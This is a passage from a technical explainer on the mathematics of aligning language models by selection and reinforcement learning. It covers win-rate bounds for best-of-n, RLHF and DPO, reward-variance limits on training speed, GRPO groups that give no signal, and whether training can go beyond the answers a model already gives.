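where E[w] is the fraction of all samples that the developer keeps. A model that imitates the kept answers perfectly has a win rate of E[w × q] / E[w] over the starting model. The mean of a product is the covariance plus the product of the means, and the mean of q is 1/2, so

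win rate = 0.5 + Cov(w, q) / E[w].

Zhang and Ranganath prove this as Theorem 5.2, with the last term averaged over prompts. For preferred-answer fine-tuning, w equals q, so the covariance is Var(q) and E[w] is 1/2, which again gives 0.5 + 2 × Var(q).

If q is the same for every answer, the covariance is zero whatever w is. A stricter filter would throw away more answers and leave the win rate at 50%. If a filter favors long answers and the judge prefers short ones, the covariance is negative and the win rate falls below 50%.

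When the judge prefers some answers to others, stricter selection raises the win rate. In the running example with answers A, B and C, suppose the developer compares each sampled answer with several random opponents and keeps it only if it beats them all. With one opponent, half the samples remain and the win rate is 53.5%, as before. With two, 26.7% remain and the win rate is 58.3%. With five, only 7.1% remain, but the win rate is 76.1%. A filter that selected A directly would do better still, keeping 10% of the samples and reaching a win rate of 87.2%.

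No filter can go higher than that in this example, because the win rate is an average of q and can't exceed the q of the starting model's best-liked answer. The same ceiling applies to every method that only reweights existing answers, including best-of-n and the ideal solutions of RLHF and DPO.

The formula also separates what the developer controls from what the model supplies. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, so for one prompt

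gain = correlation of w and q × SD(q) × SD(w) / E[w].

The correlation depends on how well the filter follows the judge's preferences. SD(q) is the square root of the prompt's preference diversity. The last factor, SD(w) / E[w], measures how unequally the filter treats the answers. If SD(q) halves, the developer needs a filter twice as uneven to get the same gain. Zhang and Ranganath suggest that this could explain why methods that generate many candidates and fine-tune on a selected few succeed.

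### Best-of-n

Best-of-n samples n answers and keeps the best one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that its win rate over the starting model is at most n/(n + 1). Suppose we sample n + 1 answers from the starting model and set one aside at random as the opponent. If there are no ties, each answer is equally likely to rank first. The opponent therefore ranks first with probability 1/(n + 1), and the best of the other n answers wins otherwise.

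They also prove that the KL divergence from the starting model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. To see why, suppose all answers have different ranks, and let u be the share of the model's answers that rank below an answer y. For best-of-n to choose y, the other n − 1 samples must all rank below it, and y could be any of the n samples. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of y by n × u^(n − 1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the chosen answers. The average of log u over those answers is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

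This formula is only an upper bound when answers repeat, though earlier papers often treated it as exact. A repeated answer takes up several positions in the ranking, and merging those positions can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a more general proof that allows different answers to have the same score.

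The table compares the two limits with the running example. Its entries apply when the developer keeps the sample with the highest reward and the judge then compares it with an answer from the starting model, using the usual preference probabilities.

| n | Highest possible win rate | Highest possible KL divergence | Win rate in the running example | KL divergence in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
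| 2 | 66.7% | 0.193 | 55.6% | 0.146 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.636 | 62.6% | 0.501 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.835 | 80.3% | 1.525 |

The running example falls short partly because, even when best-of-n finds A, the judge prefers it to B only 90% of the time.

Ties account for the rest of the shortfall, and repeated answers count as ties. If k of the n + 1 answers tie for first place, the opponent is one of them with probability k/(n + 1), in which case it wins half the time. Ties lower the win rate only when three or more answers are tied. With a two-way tie, the opponent wins with probability half of 2/(n + 1), which is 1/(n + 1), the same as without a tie.

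Beirami and colleagues give an example with two equally likely answers and a judge who always prefers the better one. Best-of-2 reaches the 62.5% win rate found earlier for this case, and no value of n exceeds 75%. With a large n, the developer almost always finds the better answer, but half the opposing answers are identical to it. The KL divergence levels off at log 2, about 0.69, while the formula log n − (n − 1)/n keeps growing.

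Repetition matters much less when a model has many possible answers. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the win rate is within (n − 1) × δ/2 of n/(n + 1). With n = 16 and no answer more common than one in a thousand, the shortfall is at most 0.75 percentage points. Repetition matters more for factual questions. Beirami and colleagues sampled answers from Google's Gemma 9B model to prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found that the formula clearly overstated the KL divergence when n was about 20.

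A developer can use fewer samples by drawing answers until one meets a fixed quality threshold. If a share s of the model's answers meet it, and the judge is decisive and ties are negligible, the win rate is 1 − s/2 and the average number of draws is 1/s. Matching the 80% win rate of best-of-4 takes 2.5 draws on average. However, the KL divergence, log(1/s), is then 0.92, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. This method doesn't favor outstanding answers over barely acceptable ones, so it has to exclude more of the distribution to reach the same win rate.

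### The trade-off between win rate and KL divergence

Developers care about KL divergence because a model that has moved less is more likely to have kept its other abilities. Gui and colleagues worked out the highest possible win rate at each level of KL divergence, again assuming a decisive judge and a practically unlimited number of possible answers. Under these assumptions, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(c × u), where u is the share of answers ranked below that answer and c sets how far the model moves.

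Best-of-n comes very close to this optimum. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n has a win rate of 66.7% and the best policy with the same KL divergence has a win rate of about 67.6%. At n = 4, the win rates are 80.0% and 80.4%.

The gap between best-of-n and the best reweighting with the same KL divergence can be much larger when the judge is undecided. In the running example, best-of-4 has a win rate of 62.6%, and the best reweighting reaches 66.6%. Best-of-4 nearly eliminates C, even though the judge only slightly prefers B to C. The best reweighting keeps C at about 17% and raises A to 49%, from 34% under best-of-4. If the judge always preferred A to B and B to C, best-of-4 would reach 74.2% and the optimum 74.7%, a gap of only 0.5 points, so most of the gap in the running example comes from the judge's indecision rather than the short list of answers.

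KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of unwanted change. Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length that their estimates of KL divergence did not reflect. They also point out that training against an estimated KL penalty can exploit errors in the estimate, whereas best-of-n does not need an estimate.

The main drawback of best-of-n is that it generates n answers for each one used. To avoid doing this on every request, Gui and colleagues developed BoNBoN, a method that trains the model on both the best and the worst of the n samples. In their dialogue experiment with n = 8, BoNBoN reached a much higher win rate than other training methods that changed answer length as little. It did better than training the model to imitate only the best answers.

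These comparisons assume that the selection score ranks answers as the judge would, but developers often use a learned reward model that makes mistakes. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure how often the reward model misjudges pairs of answers from the starting model. They prove that best-of-n can still give the best achievable guarantee on win rate if the developer chooses n well. If n is too large, best-of-n increasingly picks answers that the reward model overrates. Earlier theoretical work found best-of-n suboptimal, but it measured success by average reward instead of win rate.

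### Exponential reweighting by reward

The ideal solution of RLHF and DPO reweights each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Unlike a rank, the reward shows how much better one answer is than another. In the running example, A beats B at odds of 9 to 1, so with β equal to 1 the ratio of A's probability to B's grows by a factor of 9. Halving β squares that factor to 81.

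| β | Probability of A | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 57.2% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 68.6% | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 84.2% | 1.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.999 | 87.2% | 2.29 |

As the penalty approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 1 and the win rate approaches A's q, which is 87.2%. Of the remaining 12.8 percentage points, A loses 5 to copies of itself, 5 to B and nearly 3 to C. The KL divergence approaches log 10, or about 2.30, because A started with a probability of one tenth.

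Zhang and Ranganath regard this as an advantage of RLHF and DPO over preferred-answer fine-tuning, whose target reaches only 53.5% in the same example. They also prove that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, a model that gives only the highest-reward answers has the highest possible win rate against every opponent.

The same reweighting is possible without training. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a variant of best-of-n that picks one of the n samples at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the sample's reward. When λ is small, the method almost always picks the sample with the highest reward, and when λ is large, all n samples are almost equally likely. For a fixed λ, the distribution of selected answers approaches the exponential reweighting as n grows, and the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

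This variant can trade off average reward against KL divergence better than ordinary best-of-n. In the paper's example, three answers have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Ordinary best-of-n stays clearly below the best possible trade-off until n is about 50, while the soft version can stay close to it throughout. But when λ is small, the soft version also needs many samples, because it can't select a rare answer that isn't among them.

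### How the spread of rewards limits the gain

A further limit connects the gain in average reward to the KL divergence. Let m be the average reward under the starting model. For any positive number λ, compare the new model with the starting model reweighted by exp(λ × (r − m)). The KL divergence of the new model from that reweighted model cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

λ × gain in average reward ≤ KL + log E[exp(λ × (r − m))].

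Here KL is the new model's divergence from the starting model, and E averages over the starting model's answers. The last term grows with the spread of the rewards. Rewards are sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ² if this term is at most λ² × σ²/2 for every λ, positive or negative. Roughly, this means extreme rewards are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance σ².

Dividing by λ limits the gain to KL/λ + λ × σ²/2. This is smallest when λ = √(2 × KL)/σ, which gives

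gain in average reward ≤ √(2 × σ² × KL).

Mroueh proves this bound and uses it to explain earlier experiments, in which reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL divergence under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Doubling the largest possible gain takes four times the KL divergence. A better algorithm can't change this relationship, although the bound may not hold if very high rewards are more common than the sub-Gaussian assumption allows.

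For normally distributed rewards, best-of-n comes fairly close to the limit. Best-of-4 raises the average reward by 1.03 standard deviations, and the upper bound on the gain at its KL divergence is 1.13. For best-of-16, the gain is 1.77 and the bound is 1.92.

For a normal distribution, σ² is the variance. For other distributions, σ² is at least as large as the variance and can be much larger, so using the variance in the formula may not give a valid limit. In the running example, with q in place of the reward, the variance of q is 0.0173, and a model that always gives A has a KL divergence of 2.30. Using the variance as σ² in the formula would limit the gain in win rate to 28.3 percentage points, but the actual gain is 37.2.

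The formula fails here because A is rare. A rare answer that the judge strongly prefers adds little to the variance, but a method that can find it and concentrate on it can gain a lot. Low preference diversity therefore means that one round of preferred-answer fine-tuning can gain only a little, though stronger selection may still gain much more. The gain is zero for all methods only when the diversity is zero.

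There is a version of the bound that holds for win rate with any model and judge. As shown earlier, q is never more spread out than a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and such a number has a variance factor of 1/12. Substituting this gives

win rate ≤ 0.5 + √(KL / 6).

At the KL divergence of best-of-2 with no ties, this limit is 67.9%, close to the 67.6% that the best policy achieves.

### A test with Pythia-2.8b

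Zhang and Ranganath tested whether trained models reach the win rates that these target distributions predict. They trained Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on OpenAssistant and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the same datasets they used in their Bradley–Terry test. For each dataset, they created the starting model by training Pythia to imitate all the answers, both preferred and rejected.

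The judge was also a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b model. Given a prompt and two answers, it predicted which answer was better. Its predictions matched 68.8% of the labels in the evaluation data. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results. To simulate a judge with stronger preferences, they then multiplied the log odds by five, which turns a 60% preference into an 88% preference. They used this judge to relabel the training data and later to measure every model's win rate on the same 100 test prompts.

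Using one judge for both jobs fits the assumptions of Theorem 5.1, but the win rates then measure the judge's preferences rather than people's.

The researchers plotted observed win rates against predicted ones on OpenAssistant. Fine-tuning on preferred answers and DPO with a stronger KL penalty both performed about as predicted. With a weaker penalty, DPO fell below its prediction, and RLHF fell well below its own. The table gives the win rates of the RLHF models over their starting models.

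| Dataset | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 58.5% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 70.5% | 63.9% | 69.4% | 54.6% |

In theory, the win rate should rise steadily as β falls, as it does in the running example. But on OpenAssistant it peaked at β = 0.1, and on the other dataset it fell and then rose.

An inaccurate reward model could have caused the shortfall, so the researchers replaced it with the judge, but the results got worse. On OpenAssistant, the win rates ranged from 44.3% to 53.7%, and three of the four were below 50%.

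Replacing the reward model with the judge also added noise to training. Standard RLHF scores only the new model's answer, but the version with the judge compared that answer with a random one from the starting model. When Zhang and Ranganath trained models using the reward model with the same kind of random comparison, those models still beat the ones trained with the judge in seven of eight settings. The added noise therefore can't fully explain why more accurate preferences failed to help.

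The researchers attribute the shortfall mainly to the difficulty of optimization. They used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to train models with 72 combinations of dataset, preference estimate, objective and β. Models with lower training loss tended to have higher win rates, and this correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither β nor the source of the preference estimates was clearly related to win rate.

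Preferred-answer fine-tuning succeeds partly because its target is modest, and the model reaches it by ordinary imitation. The target of RLHF with a small β is much further from the starting model. RLHF can fall well short of its predicted win rate and still have a respectable one, such as the 66.7% on OpenAssistant.

An experiment on one small model can show that a better target doesn't always produce a better trained model, but not how large the shortfall usually is or whether RLHF has the same trouble with larger models and human judges. The evaluation also used only a hundred prompts. If each received a single win-or-lose verdict, the standard error would be about 4.9 percentage points at a win rate of 60%. More careful tuning might have improved RLHF's results, since the researchers tried three learning rates on OpenAssistant and otherwise used the software's default PPO settings, apart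 from the batch size.

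## Why reinforcement learning slows when answers score alike

As the KL penalty approaches zero, the ideal RLHF solution in the running example gives answer A almost every time, but the formula for that solution does not show how long training takes to reach it. Reinforcement learning changes a model in many small steps, and the size of each step depends on how much the rewards of the model's current answers differ. A model with a lot to gain can therefore improve very slowly when its current answers earn similar rewards.

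### Reward variance as a speed

Suppose training changes each answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the current average:

rate of change of p(y) = p(y) × (r(y) − m),

where m is the model's average reward. The average reward is the sum of p(y) × r(y), so it changes at a rate equal to the sum of p(y) × r(y) × (r(y) − m). The deviations from the average cancel, so replacing the middle r(y) with r(y) − m leaves the sum unchanged. The sum then becomes the average squared deviation, and

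rate of change of m = Var(r).

After time t, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(t × r(y)). This is the ideal RLHF solution with β = 1/t, so the earlier table for different values of β also shows how the model changes over time. The example model reaches a win rate of 68.6% at t = 1 and 84.2% at t = 2. If every reward were a tenth as large, the answers would rank in the same order, but the model would take ten times as long to reach the same probabilities.

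R. A. Fisher stated a similar result for natural selection in 1930, that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) applies the same mathematics to language models, describing reinforcement learning with an error-free checker as selection among types of answer. The variance gives only the current speed of improvement. *Universal statistics of selected values* (2016) shows that populations that start with the same mean and variance in fitness can soon diverge. In the running example, the variance of the Bradley–Terry rewards rises from 0.55 at the start to 1.38 at t = 1, as A becomes common, and falls to nearly zero once almost all answers are A.

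*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) explains that the rule above corresponds to natural-gradient training, which is impractical for large language models. If each answer had its own adjustable score and training used the ordinary gradient instead, the average reward would rise at a rate equal to the sum of p(y)² × (r(y) − m)². This rate is never higher than the variance, and the extra factor of p(y) slows learning from rare answers. At the start of the running example, the rate is about 0.08 instead of 0.55.

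### Vanishing gradients

In a neural network, answers share parameters, so the exact rate depends on the network as well as the rewards. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit that applies anyway. For any prompt, the length of the gradient of the average reward is at most

6 × L × γ × SD(r)^(2/3),

where L is the length of the answer in tokens and γ measures how strongly the model's token scores respond to changes in its parameters. If the standard deviation of the rewards falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100.

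Earlier work had shown that the gradient vanishes when a model almost always gives the same answer. The new result shows that it also vanishes when the answers vary but earn similar rewards, whether those rewards are high or low.

The researchers looked for this problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many prompts whose outputs received low rewards on average, with almost no spread. In NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage, the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, so nearly all its outputs were equally bad. There, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training on reference answers.

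Poor sampling could also have caused this pattern, because a model that rarely samples a good answer gets an unreliable estimate of the gradient. To rule that out, the researchers built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. For some examples, they left the correct label out of pretraining, so the model mostly gave labels with the same low reward. With reinforcement learning, the model still failed to reach high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, but it learned them quickly with supervised training.

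On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output all lowered it. Supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.54, and using only 1% of the labeled prompts and 40% of the supervised training steps preserved 96% of that reward. But the supervised examples came from outside the model, so this remedy adds new information instead of extracting more from the model's own samples.

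### Accurate reward models can teach slowly

In RLHF, the spread of rewards depends on the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the limit on the gradient to a limit on training time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance under the starting model, averaged over the training prompts. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold. The limit also applies to the true reward that the reward model is supposed to approximate. To prove the limit, the researchers had to show that the gradient also changes slowly when the variance is low, because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow rapidly during training.

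Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the answers the starting model is likely to produce. For a simplified model with a separate parameter for each answer, the researchers prove that training with such a reward model can be arbitrarily slow. Training can be much faster with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly if it gives a high score to one good answer that the starting model already produces reasonably often.

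Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

They tested the theory on a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B model, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the starting model's answers and answers from UltraFeedback. Another reward model kept ArmoRM's rankings but compressed the gaps between scores. They first put all the rewards on the same scale, because the variance depends on it.

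| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting model's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the starting model's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

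The reward with compressed gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting model's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, including one built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so they do not show that accuracy is generally harmful. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the learned reward models, and could fall as the language model exploited their errors.

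The best reward model also depends on the language model. Suppose a reward model gives one answer a high score and every other answer the same low score. It can quickly improve a language model that gives the high-scoring answer fairly often, but it provides almost no signal to one that hardly ever does. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with four public reward models, no single reward model was best for all of them. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every language model and produced the largest increase in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce a larger increase in true reward.

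### Groups that give no signal

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. The model generates a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and each answer receives

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the rewards, so two answers with rewards of 0.70 and 0.71 get the same advantages as two with rewards of 0 and 1. This prevents small gaps from slowing training, but it also amplifies gaps that are only noise.

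Developers often use GRPO on tasks where a program marks each answer as a pass or a fail. If every answer in a group passes, or every answer fails, each reward equals the group mean and the reward signal is zero. A KL penalty can still change the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The KL penalty dominated the updates, and the training mainly held the model near its starting point.

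If a model passes with probability p, the variance of its rewards is p × (1 − p). The chance that eight answers all get the same score, and so give no signal, is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Pass rate | Reward variance | Chance of no signal from eight answers | Largest possible rise in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 66.3% | 95 points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | 50 points |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 66.3% | 5 points |

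Prompts with pass rates of 5% and 95% have the same variance, although the first has 19 times as much room for improvement.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for pass/fail rewards, the GRPO update equals the group's standard deviation times a direction that favors the passing answers over the failing ones. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, which makes its update proportional to the variance. A prompt with a 5% pass rate produces an average update about a quarter as large as one with a 50% pass rate under GRPO, and about a fifth as large under Dr. GRPO, if the direction has the same length for both prompts.

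Groups whose answers all score alike do not bias the Dr. GRPO update, but they make it noisier and waste a lot of sampling. At a 5% pass rate, two thirds of groups contribute nothing, yet the mixed groups contribute enough that the average update is 7/8 of the exact gradient, as it is at any other pass rate.

Bay and Yearick estimated the waste using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with pass rates from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of problems would give no signal, compared with 32% for groups of 16 and 17% for groups of 64. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that the share of prompts in a batch that gave no signal varied during training, from about 30% to 99%. The share was highest at the beginning, when the model failed most problems, and near the end, when it solved most of them.

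### Discarding the silent groups

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discard every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and keep sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with 16 answers per prompt and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Four other changes raised the score to 42%, and adding the sampling rule raised it to 50%. Because they added the rule last, the eight-point gain may depend partly on the other changes. The rule required more samples, but the model needed fewer training steps, so total training time did not change much.

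*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling with groups of eight did not improve accuracy and took more computation. The paper suggests that dynamic sampling may remove correct answers and leave only inferior ones. DAPO's published rule removes whole groups rather than individual answers, so the test may have used a different version.

The number of samples this rule requires depends on how often the model produces mixed groups. In Le and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the model initially solved about 2% of the problems in each batch, and filling a batch with mixed groups required about 50 times as many samples as the batch needed. Training with this rule completed 32 steps using roughly 1.5 times as many total samples as GRPO, which completed 1,056 steps.

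*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) also objects that DAPO, by using the same group size for every prompt, tends to discard the hardest prompts and concentrate training on those of medium difficulty. It instead varies the number of samples by prompt, so that hard prompts have a better chance of producing a mixed group. *Act Only When It Pays* uses less compute by skipping prompts before sampling if they are likely to give no signal. This works because prompts that gave no signal in one pass through the data tend to give none in the next few.

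*Prompt replay* (2026) tests a method that stores useful prompts and later reuses them to generate new answers. The method greatly reduced the number of groups without a signal and reached high accuracy sooner than the baseline, but then it leveled off and the baseline caught up. In that experiment, a stronger signal made training faster without improving the final result.

### Learning from the silent groups

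Le and colleagues' method, RL-ZVP, treats mixed groups exactly as GRPO does, but it also rewards every answer in an all-correct group and penalizes every answer in an all-wrong group. It therefore uses the checker's verdicts on these groups, which GRPO loses when it subtracts the group mean. RL-ZVP also adjusts the reward or penalty for each token according to the model's uncertainty. Tokens the model was more uncertain about receive a larger reward in correct answers and a smaller penalty in wrong ones. The smaller penalty lets the model still explore the lines of reasoning that begin at those tokens.

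All-correct groups give clearer guidance than all-wrong ones. If all eight answers in a group are correct, making them more probable takes probability away from other answers, some of which may be wrong. If all eight are wrong, making them less probable shifts probability to other answers, but the group doesn't show which of those are correct.

Le and colleagues compared the methods on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives each method's accuracy, averaged over the six benchmarks, and the number of samples it used relative to GRPO.

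| Method | Samples, 1.7B model | Accuracy, 1.7B model | Samples, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 | 31.1% | 1.0 | 49.9% |
| GRPO with DAPO's sampling rule | 2.5 | 32.9% | 5.3 | 49.6% |
| RL-ZVP | 1.0 | 33.9% | 1.0 | 55.1% |

The comparison allowed DAPO's rule as many training steps as the other methods, so it used many more samples. It still did no better than plain GRPO on the larger model.

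*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) later found much less benefit from RL-ZVP. Adding it to a version of GRPO that already reused prompts kept results close to the baseline for two small Qwen3.5 models. The stronger baseline may have left less for RL-ZVP to recover. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) questions whether uncertainty is the right guide and replaces it with a token-by-token measure intended to track correctness. When training used only groups without a reward signal, this measure beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average.

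Other methods get their signal from new answers. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) makes sampling more random on prompts that have stopped giving a signal, to try to produce a mixed group again. It reports better average accuracy across several mathematics benchmarks. When every answer in a group is wrong, *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds training on a teacher model's correct solutions, which supply information that the model's own samples lack. But in the Qwen3.5 comparison, two methods that trained on a teacher's output improved results on image tasks and worsened them on text and video.

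Even a mixed group does not guarantee fast learning. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 prompts on which models improved slowly, using groups of eight answers. These prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 3.13 for prompts the models learned more readily. But 35 of the slow prompts contributed at least as often as the average for the faster prompts, so a shortage of mixed groups cannot explain why the models learned those 35 slowly.

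## Whether training can go beyond the answers a model already gives

The ceilings described so far depend on the premise that training changes how often a model gives its existing answers but adds no new ones. Under that premise, no method can raise the win rate above the average preference of the starting model's best-liked answer, which is 87.2% in the example with A, B and C. Taken literally, though, the premise rules out almost nothing, because a real language model assigns some probability to every token at every step, and therefore to almost every possible text, including proofs that nobody has written yet.

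Sampling settings can rule out more answers. With a top-p cutoff of 0.95, for example, the model draws each token only from the most probable ones that together make up 95% of the probability, so an answer that needs any other token cannot appear. Even without a cutoff, most possible texts are too improbable to appear in practice.

### Coverage and rare answers

A judge can label only answers the model samples. An answer with probability p appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, 20,000 samples give about a 2% chance of seeing the answer, and reaching a 50% chance takes about 693,000. The practical limit is therefore coverage, the probability the starting model gives to good answers.

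Coverage depends on the total probability of all good answers, because any exact wording of a long answer is rare. If an answer has 500 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.97, the whole text has a probability of about one in four million. The model may still answer well nearly every time, because many slightly different texts are equally good.

### The sharpening account

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out how many samples a model needs to improve without outside feedback. They define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards the answers it scores highest itself. Their proofs use the simplest such score, the log-probability of the whole answer under the starting model. Whether a model's own scores can be trusted is a separate question.

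They call a model sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the starting model's most probable answer with probability at least 1 − δ.

The most probable answer can be hard to find because choosing the most probable token at each step may miss it. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. Four equally likely tokens can follow X, but only one can follow Y. Choosing the most probable token at each step gives an answer that starts with X and has probability 0.15, while the answer that starts with Y has probability 0.4. Huang and colleagues prove that this method does find the most probable answer when that answer's probability exceeds one half, so a moderate amount of sharpening is enough.

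The coverage coefficient C is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most probable answer. For a single prompt, 1/p is the average number of samples needed to see that answer once. A few hard prompts can dominate C. If p is one half on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the rest, C is about 10,000.

Their lower bound applies to any algorithm that learns about the starting model only by sampling answers and reading off their probabilities. In the worst case, such an algorithm needs a number of samples at least proportional to

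C × log|Π| / (ε² × (1 + log(C/ε))),

where |Π| is the number of models that the learner has to tell apart. Apart from the logarithm, ten times worse coverage means ten times as many samples.

Fine-tuning can nearly match this bound. The method samples many answers to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and trains the model to imitate it, which amounts to best-of-n with the model's own probability as the score. The number of samples it needs is at most proportional to

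C × log|Π| × log(1/δ) / (δ × ε²),

ignoring the allowed chance of failure. For a fixed δ, this differs from the lower bound only by logarithmic factors, so no method with the same access can do much better in the worst case. The proof assumes that the network can represent the distribution of the selected answers. Drawing more samples on harder prompts can reduce the cost further, replacing 1/ε² with 1/ε.

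Online exploration can remove the dependence on C. The algorithm updates the model as it goes and samples from the updated version, with a bonus for exploring, rather than drawing every sample from the starting model. If one answer carries information about others, the algorithm doesn't have to wait for each rare answer to appear by chance. The bound then depends on how hard the class of models is to explore. In the worst case, this difficulty can be as large as a related measure of coverage, so exploration helps only when the models have a structure the algorithm can use. The proof also requires a clear gap between the probabilities of the most probable answer and the next one.

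Huang and colleagues also tested whether the most probable answers are good ones. For seven models on six tasks, they sampled 50 answers and kept the one with the highest probability. This was more accurate than choosing the most probable token at each step in 24 of the 42 model-task combinations and less accurate in 18.

### Success in at least one of k attempts

For tasks with checkable answers, researchers often measure coverage by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving that problem at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems.

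*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one answer per problem (k = 1), but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32B model solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after it at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

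Lucky guesses could inflate these results, since a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. To check, the researchers read the starting model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. This is less of a concern for the programming results, because guessing is unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

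When the two curves cross, the trained model has become less likely to solve some problems. Suppose the starting model solves every problem with probability 2%. Training raises this to 80% on half the problems and lowers it to 0.01% on the other half. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 51%.

Yue and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence about where the trained model's correct solutions came from, which the crossing does not show. The starting model could also solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model solved. It also gave the trained model's answers relatively high probability, though this test used only two problems. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, likewise found that training raised pass@1, but that when the models had more attempts, training generally lost more solutions than it gained.

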